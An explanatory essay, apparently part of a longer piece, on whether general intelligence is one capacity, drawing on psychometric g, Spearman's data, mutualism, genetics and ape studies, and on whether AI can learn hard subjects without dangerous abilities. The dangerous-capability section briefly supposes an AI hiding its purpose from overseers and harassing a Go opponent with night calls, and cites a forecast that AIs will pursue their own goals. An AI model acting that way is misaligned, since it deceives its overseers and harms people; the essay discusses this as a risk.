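# Is general intelligence one thing, and can an AI learn hard subjects without becoming dangerous?

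## What do "general intelligence" and "dangerous capability" mean?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and act well in a wide variety of domains, including ones nobody prepared the learner for. Humans have a good deal of it and a chess program has none. Researchers in AI safety, the field that works on keeping AI systems from causing harm, disagree about whether it is one capacity or a loose name for many. Plenty of people would like an AI that designs drugs or proves theorems, but hardly anyone wants one that deceives its operators or helps a stranger build a weapon. A developer who builds the useful abilities may get the harmful ones too if they all draw on the same capacity, but can leave the harmful ones out if they draw on different capacities.

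Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who leans strongly towards the view that general intelligence is a single capacity, reframed the issue in the wiki article *General intelligence*. He asked how much an AI whose natural design lets it do X would have to change before it could do Y. The answer may be hardly anything, as with driving blue cars and driving red ones, or nearly everything, as with the program AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go and could do nothing else. The serious arguments are about the pairs in between, such as whether an AI could, at a given moment, be a superb materials engineer and know next to nothing about human psychology, or whether it could make excellent predictions without being most of the way to being able to act on them.

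Yudkowsky traces the disagreement to two beliefs. The first is about how far interesting problems break down, below the surface, into the same few kinds of subproblem. The second is about whether a general learner is a good tool for a given problem, compared with a method designed for that problem alone. Even if two fields shared most of their subproblems, a specialised tool might still be cheaper in each, which would give developers a commercial reason to build narrow systems.

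### What the definition leaves out

Yudkowsky observes that bees are born able to build hives and beavers able to build dams, while a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb inside it. He calls whatever gives humans this range "general intelligence" and leaves open what it is. He also defines it more tightly as the ability to model many domains and to make plans within and across them. This definition includes goal pursuit, which means choosing actions because one expects them to bring about an outcome (the literature also calls this agency, or consequentialism). That makes it a poor choice for investigating whether broad learning brings long-range planning with it, since it already counts planning as part of general intelligence.

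Generality is also different from human-level performance. Humans evolved piece by piece and have specialised abilities for running, throwing stones and outwitting each other. A mind without those abilities might learn an enormous range of things and still be weaker than a person overall, while a narrow machine can beat every human at its one task. The meaning of "general intelligence" has drifted so far that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mostly avoid the terms "human-level" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in the online companion to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a section of that companion, lists several things a speaker might mean, from the mix of abilities that produced human civilisation to the point when nobody bothers to argue any longer about whether people or machines are smarter.

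General intelligence is also different from IQ, because IQ tests measure differences between people. Yudkowsky draws a comparison with someone trying to build the first aeroplane, who should ask how birds stay up at all and would learn little from a statistic on which pigeons fly slightly better than others.

Arguments about AI also often rely on the distinction between skill and learning ability. Skill is how well a system performs a task now, however it came to do so. Learning ability is how efficiently it gains new skills from a given amount of experience and prior knowledge. A tourist who has memorised a phrasebook may speak better Hungarian than a gifted linguist on their first day in Budapest, but will not by their hundredth day.

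Some people reject the concept of general intelligence on the ground that humans are not general either. Yann LeCun, a Turing Prize winner who was then leaving Meta, argued on a podcast in December 2025 that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is an illusion (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). People are bad at chess, he said, because they lack the memory to search many lines of play. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun had confused general with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise somewhat, but said that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

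LeCun and three co-authors then made the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which proposes dropping AGI as a goal. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence* quotes their answer to Hassabis, which is that the brain covers only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems, and we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots. An older sceptical essay, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, illustrates the same point by noting that a human will be hopeless at predicting what a complicated computer program does if it is picked at random from all the possible ones.

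All of this is true, but it doesn't contradict the definition. Yudkowsky himself gives an example of a problem no physical mind could solve without cheating (reversing a secure cryptographic hash) and points out that such problems don't make the breadth of human learning any less remarkable. In place of general intelligence, Goldfeder and colleagues propose an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. Such a system would count as generally intelligent on the definition above, so the new name doesn't reduce any worry about what else it could learn.

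### What would make it one thing

A natural category, which philosophers call a natural kind, is a grouping whose members share an underlying cause, so that knowing some of their properties lets one predict others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* contrasts "water", "dog" and "hurricane" with "things that make a noise when stepped on". We can guess many other facts about a thing from knowing that it is a dog, but none from knowing that it makes a noise when stepped on. Some categories only seem natural. Jade looks like one mineral, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) explains that the name covers two distinct minerals.

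So is general intelligence like water or like jade? Three tests, each harder to pass than the last, help to sort this out.

The first is whether the abilities correlate. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relationship. At 1, one score determines the other exactly, while at 0 a straight line doesn't help estimate one from the other. The square of the correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for. Yudkowsky cites a correlation of 0.67 between students' French and English scores and mistakenly reads it as 67% of the variation. The correct share is 0.67 squared, or about 45%. When every test in a set correlates positively with every other, psychologists call this a positive manifold.

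For some purposes, a concept only needs to group things that tend to go together. Scott Alexander (2023) argues in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* that ordinary concepts are bundles of useful correlations. "Strength" is a good word because grip strength and biceps strength go together often enough, though not always. He puts the correlation between the verbal and mathematical halves of the SAT, the American college admission test, at 0.72, and the correlation between the grip strength of a person's two hands at 0.76. He concludes that intelligence exists in the same sense that strength does.

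That is a fair answer to people who call the word meaningless, but it is much less help to a developer. A correlation of 0.72 leaves nearly half the variation unexplained, and it describes people who grew up in the usual ways. Arm strength and leg strength correlate too, yet some people train only their arms. A correlation can show whether abilities go together in the systems we have, but not whether they must.

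To pass the second test, the correlations must have a single cause. Statisticians represent such a cause with a factor, an unobserved variable that would account for the correlations among the scores if it existed. The general factor, or g, summarises what many tests share. Suppose French correlates 0.88 with the factor, as in Yudkowsky's example, and that French and English have nothing else in common. The correlation between the two subjects is then the product of their correlations with the factor. If the subjects correlate at 0.67, English must correlate with the factor at about 0.76 (0.88 × 0.76 ≈ 0.67). With many tests, a single factor has to reproduce every pairwise correlation at once, which may not be possible.

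A principal component looks similar but implies less. It is a weighted sum of the scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between subjects as possible. Any set of test scores has a first principal component, so finding one is not a discovery, but the share of variation it captures may be informative. With ten uncorrelated tests, it captures 10% of the variation. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.3, it captures 37%.

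Even a factor that fits the data well only suggests a cause. Alexander lists schooling, childhood nutrition, lead exposure, practice at taking tests, age and genes as reasons why human abilities rise and fall together. A reply to him, *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, suggests that the amount of computation may act as g for AI systems, even though these systems consist of distinct functions and describing them requires breaking "intelligence" up. More computation could then improve all of a system's abilities while still leaving it possible to remove one, just as a hospital can close one ward even if a bigger budget has improved every department.

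Yudkowsky thinks people are too quick to see separate causes. An ancient Greek who knew nothing of the cerebellum would have thought sailing a ship and working an anvil were entirely different, but on one hypothesis the cerebellum handles real-time control of movement for both. Yudkowsky argues that since learning more revealed this shared mechanism, we should expect further discoveries to reveal others. But discoveries can also reveal differences, as when mineralogists found that jade was two substances, not one. Yudkowsky acknowledges that arguing about people's psychology can't provide data about the world.

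"A single cause" can include several ingredients. The philosopher Richard Boyd held that many natural kinds, especially biological species, are clusters of properties that keep occurring together because some of the properties make the others more likely or because some mechanism keeps them together. No single property is essential to membership, and the boundaries of the kind are vague. This fits general intelligence rather well, since Yudkowsky's own guess at its basis includes new algorithms, improved old ones, bigger brains and other resources. It also makes the second test harder to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Carl Craver's objection that deciding where one mechanism stops and the next begins always involves some convention.

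The third test avoids some of that trouble because we can check whether predictions come true. To pass it, the cause must let us predict abilities that nobody has tested yet. If the lamp, the radio and the fridge all die at once, a power cut explains it, and we can predict that the electric oven is dead too. Shared schooling passes the second test for school subjects but fails the third. Good marks in French and history may both come from a good school, but they are little help in predicting whether the pupil can sail. For AI, passing would mean that a developer could use a new model's scores in mathematics, coding and translation to predict how persuasive it will be before anyone tests its persuasiveness.

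### Realists and pluralists

Researchers often interpret the evidence on these questions to fit the answers they already hold. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two poles of opinion. Intelligence realists hold that intelligence is the same universal computational process wherever it occurs, and that scientists can discover this process and rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists reject all of these claims and hold that intelligence consists of many processes with no common measure, each of which makes sense only in the environment that shaped it.

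The best evidence for the realist view is that larger language models improve steadily across very different tasks. If each ability needed its own mechanism, it would be odd for one training method to improve so many at once. Pluralists answer that the huge training text contains patterns for every one of those tasks, so a model can learn each separately, and that humans chose the tests. Unlike the realist view, the pluralist view predicts that abilities the training text covers poorly should lag behind.

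Pluralists use the desert ant as an example. It crosses featureless ground, keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled, and uses this to compute the way home. This method would fail badly in a forest full of obstacles and landmarks. Different ways of navigating work best in different places, so there seems to be no best navigator. A realist will say that ants and humans both solve one abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty. A pluralist will reply that this "one problem" exists only in the observer's description. It is hard to see what observation could settle this disagreement.

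The ant is a good argument against a universal ranking and a universal best algorithm, but not against breadth, which is what Yudkowsky's definition picks out. A person can learn to cross the desert by compass and the sea by the stars. Someone who rejects realism entirely can still suspect that skill at engineering and skill at deceit have a common source in the AI systems people actually build.

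Pluralism also has a drawback, which Oldenburg and colleagues describe. If every strategy that works in its niche counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent, and calling a species intelligent explains nothing. They suggest that it would then be more useful to study other properties, such as danger to other agents. Safety research would lose little by studying those properties instead.

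Most researchers fall somewhere between realism and pluralism. A researcher may believe that intelligence has a single underlying process and still test abilities one at a time, because no universal measure is practical yet. The distinction matters mainly because it affects what risks people expect. Realists tend to look for one large danger, a superintelligent agent, and one general solution, while pluralists expect many smaller dangers that need separate solutions.

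### Dangerous capability and propensity

The term "dangerous capability" covers two rather different things: an ability that would let a system cause severe harm itself, and an ability that would let someone cause severe harm by using the system.

Some dangerous capabilities are knowledge of a hazardous field, such as what makes a virus more contagious. This knowledge can be written down in a book, and it has no effect until somebody uses it. It can also be divided into separate items, which a developer could at least try to list and leave out.

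Another dangerous capability is carrying out long plans against opposition, which includes noticing obstacles, getting around them, recovering from setbacks and hiding one's purpose from people who would interfere. Yudkowsky contrasts AlphaGo, which planned against Lee Sedol using only legal moves on the board, with a general AI that has the same aim. The general AI might work out that a tired opponent plays worse, that people need sleep, that a ringing telephone wakes them and that some internet services can place calls. Each of these facts belongs to a different domain, and a planner that knew about telephones but nothing about sleep would never think of phoning the opponent at night to tire him. So planning against people in the open world seems to need breadth in a way that knowing virology does not, and there is no reason to expect both kinds of capability to be equally hard to separate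 from useful ones.

The strongest claims of inseparability concern planning. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay that says it does not speak for Yudkowsky or Soares, claims that one can't have "a genius engineer who isn't also a genius schemer". This claim rests on the idea that general intelligence is all or nothing, which is much more than the three tests require, since a cluster with vague edges can be a natural category and still come in degrees.

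Yudkowsky and Soares are milder on this point. In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they agree that intelligence consists of multiple skills but say these overlap substantially. If one sister composes better music and the other writes better novels, neither is plainly smarter. But if one is better at a single thing and the other is better at two thousand, it is silly to call them equal. This is a good reason to accept that a machine could be smarter than a person, but it leaves open whether the two thousand advantages share one cause or each have their own.

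Capability, or what a system can do, also differs from propensity, or what it tends to do. Locksmiths have the skills to burgle houses, but few do. LeCun relies on this distinction when he says, in the podcast that The Decoder reported, that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are two different things. He is right about the concepts, but the distinction is incomplete reassurance because a system with no inclination to do harm may still do it for a user who has one. Capability and propensity may also be linked in practice. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that powerful AIs will probably pursue goals of their own, because stubborn pursuit of goals is useful for so many tasks.

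### Having one ability without another

Separation means having one ability without another, and people who argue about it often have different things in mind.

An AI may in principle be able to learn hard subjects without becoming dangerous. Similarly, someone could speak perfect English without knowing any swear words, because no rule of grammar depends on them. But even if such an AI is possible, that doesn't mean anyone knows how to train it.

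Known training methods may be able to teach one skill without teaching a related one. Driving schools, for example, routinely train people who can drive a car but not an articulated lorry.

A gap in ability may also last as the learner keeps learning. A colour-blind person who takes up painting will still confuse the same colours after twenty years of practice. But if a haulage firm hires someone who has just learned to drive a car, she will soon be driving lorries, and will learn faster than someone who had never driven. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers call that head start "transfer", meaning improvement in one task caused by training on another.

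AlphaGo shows that superhuman Go does not require general intelligence. People used a method they already have to build that one ability into a system that cannot learn anything except Go. This is poor evidence about systems that can learn other subjects. It may be quite possible to build an AI materials engineer that has no grasp of psychology, but if it learns as widely as the definition of general intelligence requires, it will stay ignorant of psychology only until it has a reason to study people and a source of information about them.

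## Do human test scores show a single general ability?

Psychologists have argued about whether test scores show a single general ability since 1904, when the British psychologist Charles Spearman published a paper on general intelligence. Spearman wanted to know whether the abilities that schools reward are related to one another, or to a simple skill such as hearing which of two notes is higher. He tested 123 people, most of them pupils at a village school in Berkshire or at a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow. For the hearing test, he plucked a monochord, a single-stringed instrument whose pitch he could change by tiny amounts, and looked for the smallest difference a child could judge correctly about eight times in ten.

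All the abilities correlated positively. These are his raw figures for the preparatory school, where the pitch and music columns rest on the 22 boys who took music lessons:

| | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
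| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

The 0.67 between French and English is the figure that Yudkowsky misread, although Spearman's own paper has a footnote on squaring correlations.

He proposed that one shared quantity, which he later called g, explains all the correlations in the table. A test's correlation with g is its "loading". The correlation between two tests should then be the product of their loadings, so we can calculate the loadings from the table. To find the loading for English, we multiply its correlation with Classics by its correlation with French, then divide by the correlation between Classics and French. The loadings of Classics and French cancel, leaving the square of the loading for English. This is 0.78 × 0.67 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.63, so the loading is about 0.79.

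Any other pair of columns should work as well as Classics and French for estimating English's loading. The ten possible pairs give estimates from 0.75 to 0.88, most of them near 0.80. If g fully explained the correlations and the measurements were perfect, all ten would be identical, so the fit is respectable for a sample of about two dozen schoolboys. Modern software estimates the loadings of all the tests at once by finding the values that best reproduce the whole table, and it reports how closely they match it.

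Spearman then claimed more than his data supported. Measurement error lowers correlations, so he corrected for it in the correlation between intelligence and sensory discrimination. The corrected correlation was 1.01 in the village school and 1.04 in the preparatory school. He averaged these with the results of a second method and concluded that the two abilities had exactly the same common element. The correction works in principle. When he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of marks on a target, it recovered a correlation of 1.00 from raw scores that correlated at 0.52. But no true correlation can exceed 1, and figures of 1.01 and 1.04 mostly show how rough the method was with so few children.

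He also found an exception. What two Latin exercises had in common overlapped by only 74% with what two French exercises had in common, so the exercises in each language seemed to share a small ability specific to that language. When he stated his general law, he attributed the correlations to a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". By allowing for a group of functions, he conceded much of what his critics would later argue.

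### What later test batteries found

Positive correlations between scores on different mental tasks are among the best-replicated findings in psychology. In *If you are good at one intelligence task*, Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) gave each person a random selection of six to eight tasks from a set of 62. Of the 1,891 correlations between pairs of tasks, 1,847 were positive. The average correlation was 0.41, and even the task least related to the others had an average correlation of 0.18 with them. Because each person did only a few tasks, the researchers had to combine results from many overlapping groups to estimate the full set of correlations.

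Researchers give different estimates of how much variation in test scores g accounts for, partly because they measure different things. *A General Dimension of Genetic Sharing Across Diverse Cognitive Traits* (de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues) puts it at about 25% to 50%, depending on the tests and the people taking them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40% to 60%, but for the first principal component, which also includes some variation specific to single tests. In the seven tests that de la Fuente and colleagues analysed, the first component captured 35.8% of the variation and the general factor captured 26.5%.

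Different sets of tests can yield almost the same g, contrary to an old complaint that g depends on which tests the psychologist chose. In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) studied 436 adults, mostly twins who had grown up apart and their spouses. They took three separately designed batteries, 42 tests in all, during a week of assessments. The researchers extracted a g from each battery, and the correlations between the three were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

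In *Still just 1 g* (2008), Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard repeated the exercise with five batteries and a group of Dutch seamen. The correlations between the batteries' general factors were 0.95 or higher, except those involving one battery of only four tests, which were as low as 0.77. Children's tests agree slightly less well. In *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?* (2013), Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues expected all five correlations to exceed 0.95. Three did, and the other two were 0.89 and 0.92.

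So the choice of test battery matters little as long as the battery is broad. It matters more when the tests come from outside the tradition of intelligence testing. Kaufman and colleagues (2012) compared the g from cognitive tests with the g from school achievement tests and found an average correlation of 0.83, which leaves about 31% of the variation in one unexplained by the other.

The general factor, g, doesn't explain all the correlations between tests. In 1938 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that the mind has several independent "primary" abilities and no general one. He was wrong, because his primary abilities correlated with each other too, but he was right that tests form clusters. For example, vocabulary scores correlate more strongly with reading comprehension scores than with scores on tests of mentally rotating shapes.

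In a 1993 survey of more than 460 data sets, John Carroll combined both men's ideas by arranging abilities in three layers, or strata, with dozens of narrow skills at the bottom, a handful of broad abilities such as memory, processing speed and reasoning in the middle, and g at the top. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which many test designers now use, combines these layers with Raymond Cattell and John Horn's earlier distinction between fluid ability (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised ability (using what one has learned).

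The middle layer is less settled than the diagram suggests. Horn used the distinction between fluid and crystallised ability to argue that g does not exist. Johnson and Bouchard (2005) point out that studies have repeatedly contradicted the original theory's prediction that genes influence fluid ability more than crystallised ability.

Tests also differ greatly in how much they reflect g. In the 2004 study by Johnson and colleagues, a test of working out relationships in a family tree had a g loading of 0.85, while a test of tracing a path through a grid of dots had a loading of 0.31. g therefore accounts for 72% of the variation in the family tree test (0.85 squared) and 10% in the dot test. The rest is partly measurement error, but Johnson and colleagues found that much of it is real ability that other batteries can also measure.

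### Four explanations

Kovacs and Conway (2016) point out in *Process Overlap Theory* that whenever every correlation in a table is positive, it is always mathematically possible to extract a general factor (g) that correlates positively with every test. Finding g therefore adds nothing to finding the positive correlations, which are what need explaining. Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric g", the statistic, from "psychological g", a single thing in people that causes the correlations. Nearly everyone accepts the statistic, but there is disagreement about what causes the correlations.

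Spearman thought test scores had a common cause, and regarded g as a kind of "mental energy", according to Science News' *Essence of g*. Arthur Jensen, the best-known later defender of g, proposed that people differ in the speed of their mental operations, and Hans Eysenck emphasised how efficiently nerves transmit signals. Neither idea requires a special reasoning organ that people use for everything. Jensen denied that g was a mental process, because researchers could discover a process by studying one person but could discover a factor only by comparing many. A common cause of this sort would be more like the quality of the fuel in a fleet of lorries, which affects the engine, the heater and the crane without being part of any of them. Nobody has found such a cause. The condition of the brain's white matter, a promising candidate, explains about 10% of the variation in g.

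Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that scores on different tests can correlate without one cause common to all of them. In his model, the mind contains a very large number of small, independent processes, which he called "bonds", and each test uses a random sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples share some bonds. People whose shared bonds are good tend to do well on both tests, even though no individual bond is general.

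*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposes that abilities correlate because they help each other grow, which it calls mutualism, a term from ecology. For example, a child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, which then helps the child guess the meanings of more words from context.

A simple version with two abilities shows how this produces correlations without a common cause. Suppose each ability ends up at its own natural limit plus a fifth of the other's level, and the two limits are unrelated and vary equally between people. If *m* is the strength of the help (here 0.2), the adult abilities will correlate at 2*m* ÷ (1 + *m*²), or about 0.38. That is close to the average correlation in the study with 62 tasks.

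Kovacs and Conway's own explanation, process overlap theory, modifies Thomson's. In their view, tests draw on some processes that are specific to one kind of material, such as words or shapes, and on "executive" processes, which control attention and keep a goal in mind. Tests of every kind need executive processes more often than they need any specific process. Someone who loses track of the instructions, for example, will do badly on both a number series and a jigsaw. But there are several executive processes, and different tests need different combinations of them, so they do not form one general ability.

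Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) explain how this also accounts for clusters. All tests draw on the general pool, but only tests of similar material share the same specific processes, so those tests correlate more strongly with each other. Thomson's random samples would not produce clusters without an addition to his theory.

### Two causes, one table of correlations

To see whether the correlations can show which explanation is right, suppose first that a single common cause produces all the correlations among three tests, A, B and C. Their loadings on g are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings.

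Suppose Thomson was right, and there is a pool of 1,000 independent processes, each of which varies equally between people. A person's score is the sum of the processes that the test uses. Test A uses a random 64% of the pool, B 49% and C 36%. About 49% of A's 640 processes, or 314, will also be in B. The correlation between two tests is the number of processes they share divided by the square root of the product of their totals.

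| Tests | Correlation from one common cause | Processes in both tests | Correlation from shared processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 314 | 314 ÷ √(640 × 490) = 0.56 |
| A and C | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 230 | 230 ÷ √(640 × 360) = 0.48 |
| B and C | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 176 | 176 ÷ √(490 × 360) = 0.42 |

The size of the pool cancels out, so the expected correlation is always the square root of the product of the two shares. This works for any set of loadings, because squaring each loading gives a share of the pool. A factor analyst given this table would report a g that explains 64% of the variation in A. On the first account, that 64% is the influence of one cause, and on the second it is the proportion of a thousand unrelated processes that A uses. Kovacs and Conway quote the statistician David Bartholomew and two co-authors, who proved that there is "no statistical means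 of distinguishing between the two".

This also makes the agreement between batteries weaker evidence for a general ability. If tests sample the pool at random, the rule about shares holds between tests from different batteries as well as within one. The g from each battery would therefore correlate perfectly with the g from every other, even if the mind contained no general ability. The near-perfect correlations in *Just one g* are good evidence that psychologists are measuring something stable, but we would see them whichever man was right.

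The accounts do differ on how an improvement would affect test scores. Improving the common cause would raise A, B and C in proportion to their loadings, whereas improving a few dozen of Thomson's processes would not change the score on a test that used none of them.

Average scores on some intelligence tests have risen from one generation to the next, which is called the Flynn effect. Kovacs and Conway report gains of up to 15 IQ points per generation on tests of abstract reasoning such as Raven's Matrices, in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Scores on vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose only 2 or 3 points in half a century. If g had risen, vocabulary should have gained more than Raven's Matrices, at least according to the loadings in *Just one g*, which were about 0.81 for vocabulary and 0.67 for Raven's Matrices. Some defenders of g reply that the Flynn effect has nothing to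 do with g and reflects narrower abilities. They may be right, but that would mean abstract reasoning can improve a lot with hardly any change in general ability.

### Evidence from genes

If g has a biological cause, the same DNA variants should affect many abilities. De la Fuente and colleagues looked for such variants in data from the UK Biobank, a health study whose participants were mostly aged 40 to 70 when they joined. They used seven tests, including reaction time, memory for pairs of cards, pattern completion, and joining numbers and letters in alternating order. Between 11,263 and 331,679 people took each test.

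A genetic correlation measures how far the genetic variants that go with higher scores on one test also go with higher scores on another. All the genetic correlations were positive, with an average of 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the scores themselves. A single genetic factor accounted for an average of 58% of the genetic variation in each test, ranging from 95% for the number-and-letter task to 9% for reaction time. The low figure for reaction time counts against the idea that g is simply mental speed, though pressing a button quickly may be a poor measure of how fast someone thinks. The researchers found a similar average genetic correlation, 0.52, with four other tests and 6,950 people in a Scottish study.

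They also found 30 regions of the genome associated with the general genetic factor. In another analysis, they found 24 regions whose effects on the seven tests did not fit the pattern expected if they acted through that factor. Three regions were on both lists. One of the 24 contains a variant of the APOE gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The variant affected most of the tests roughly in line with their loadings but had no detectable effect on verbal and numerical reasoning, which varies little with age in this group.

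These results show that the positive correlations don't come only from schooling or familiarity with tests. But the common variants in the analysis explained only about 12% of the variation in test scores, and the general genetic factor about 8%. All the participants had European ancestry and lived in the United Kingdom.

Evidence of shared genes can't settle which explanation is correct either, as de la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge. A variant that improved one of Thomson's processes would affect every test that used it. Under mutualism, a variant that helped only with learning words would also become associated with reasoning, because a bigger vocabulary helps reasoning grow. Geneticists would find variants with broad effects in either case.

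### Evidence from growth

Mutualism can be tested more directly, since it predicts what will happen to the same people later. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, gave a vocabulary test and a test of reasoning about patterns to 785 people aged 14 to 25. About a year and a half later, 566 of them took both tests again. The researchers modelled each person's gain like this:

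gain in vocabulary = β × earlier vocabulary + γ × earlier reasoning

The gain in reasoning has a matching equation. β allows for the tendency of high scorers to improve less, and γ measures how much one ability helps the other. If a single general ability drives all growth, neither ability should help the other directly. In Cattell's theory, people use fluid ability to acquire knowledge, so reasoning should help vocabulary but not the reverse. Mutualism predicts that each ability helps the other.

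The mutualism model fit the data much better than the other two. On a common measure of misfit, where values below 0.05 are good and values above 0.08 are poor, it scored 0.000, compared with 0.099 for Cattell's model and 0.107 for the model with a single general ability. It still did best after a penalty for being the most complicated of the three. The effects were moderate. Being one standard deviation higher in vocabulary went with an extra gain of 0.20 standard deviations in reasoning, and being one standard deviation higher in reasoning went with an extra gain of 0.16 standard deviations in vocabulary.

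Mutualism also predicts stronger effects in younger children, whose abilities have had less time to become correlated. A replication, *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found effects of 0.33 and 0.45 from vocabulary to reasoning at successive waves of testing, and 0.22 and 0.28 from reasoning to vocabulary. Only the effects from vocabulary to reasoning were clearly larger than in the adolescents. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non-verbal reasoning in children* followed children with and without language disorder from age 7 to 13, using a different reasoning test, and again found effects in both directions, between 0.13 and 0.28.

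This evidence should move someone who believes in a common cause a fair amount, but there are reasons for caution. Two tests are a thin basis for judging any theory of general ability, and none of these researchers changed anyone's vocabulary to see whether reasoning improved. Every test also contains some error, so a child's vocabulary score carries information about their true reasoning ability that their reasoning score misses. This would make vocabulary appear to predict gains in reasoning even if it did nothing to cause them. The tests in the 2017 study were quite reliable, so I don't expect error to explain the whole effect, but it could explain some of it.

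Some evidence fits mutualism less well. The strongest version of the theory predicts that g will account for more of the variation as children grow up, but Kievit and colleagues report no clear sign of this. They also cite research that found the structure of abilities fairly stable between the ages of two and a half and ten. In the replication, children who gained more than expected in one ability tended to gain more in the other, with a correlation of 0.30. So something besides the abilities' effects on each other was raising both, perhaps better schools, better health or a general ability.

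A mixture of causes seems most likely. Tests could share some processes while abilities also help each other grow and a few influences, such as nutrition, affect the whole brain. The evidence makes it hard to believe that a single quantity alone explains the correlations between test scores.

### What follows if there is no single cause

People who deny that a single cause explains the correlations between test scores, such as Thomson, van der Maas and Kovacs, can still use an IQ test to predict who will struggle at school. In the worked example, if a person scores one standard deviation above average on A, the best guess is that they will score 0.56 of a standard deviation above average on B, whether the correlation comes from mental energy or from 314 shared processes. The links between g and education, income and health also hold whichever theory is right.

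Kovacs and Conway (2019) suggest thinking of IQ as an index of many specific abilities, much as the cost of living is an index of the prices of bread, rent and petrol. The cost of living is useful for negotiating wages, but it doesn't cause the prices it summarises. On this view, IQ likewise summarises specific abilities but doesn't cause them.

However, an index is a poor guide to what an intervention will change. A government can lower the cost of living by subsidising bread without changing rents. Similarly, if IQ is an index, a programme that raises scores on one kind of test need not improve anything else. Attempts at brain training have mostly had this disappointing result. Two people with the same IQ may also have quite different abilities.

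The correlations also come from people, who all have human brains and had something like a human childhood. If abilities correlate because they helped each other develop, a learner that developed differently might show a different pattern. Researchers have reported general factors in mice and in language models, but those need their own explanations, which can't come from the human data.

Finally, correlations between people's test scores don't show which abilities any one person uses to take the tests. Kovacs and Conway give the example of John, who does well on both a vocabulary test and a test of mentally rotating shapes. From the correlations, we can infer that if John beats most people on one test, he will probably beat most people on the other, but not that he used the same general ability for both. If he did, an injury that damaged that ability should impair his performance on both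 tests. Neurologists have had many opportunities to check this prediction.

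## What do other animals and brain injuries show?

IQ tests compare people with one another, but Yudkowsky prefers to compare species. Humans are better than chimpanzees at building ships, proving theorems and landing probes on Mars, and humans can't have evolved specifically to prove theorems or reach Mars. If each task needed its own mental machinery, it would be a strange coincidence for humans to have all of it. So Yudkowsky infers that the tasks require much of the same mental work, and that something in the human brain does this work better.

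The comparison involves only two species, though, and they differ in more than their brains. Engineers learn from teachers and books and use tools that earlier engineers invented. A human who grew up alone in a forest wouldn't land a probe on Mars either. Perhaps people do so many things well because they inherit other people's solutions.

### Children and apes

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues for this explanation in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He describes European explorers who starved in places where local people had fed their families for generations. The explorers had human brains, but nobody had taught them what to eat or how to prepare it.

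The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his collaborators defend a related idea, the cultural intelligence hypothesis. They think humans evolved special skills for communicating with other people, learning from them and understanding what they want, and that children use these skills to acquire most of their other skills. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres, and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of food hidden under a cup when somebody moves the cups. The other six concerned the social world, such as following a person's gaze.

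If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have beaten the apes by a similar margin on both kinds of task. If humans have special skills for learning from each other, children too young for school should have been far ahead on the social tasks but level with the apes on the physical ones. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct responses:

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
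|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using noise to find hidden food | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Getting food with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Gesturing to get hidden food | 72 | 74 | 73 |

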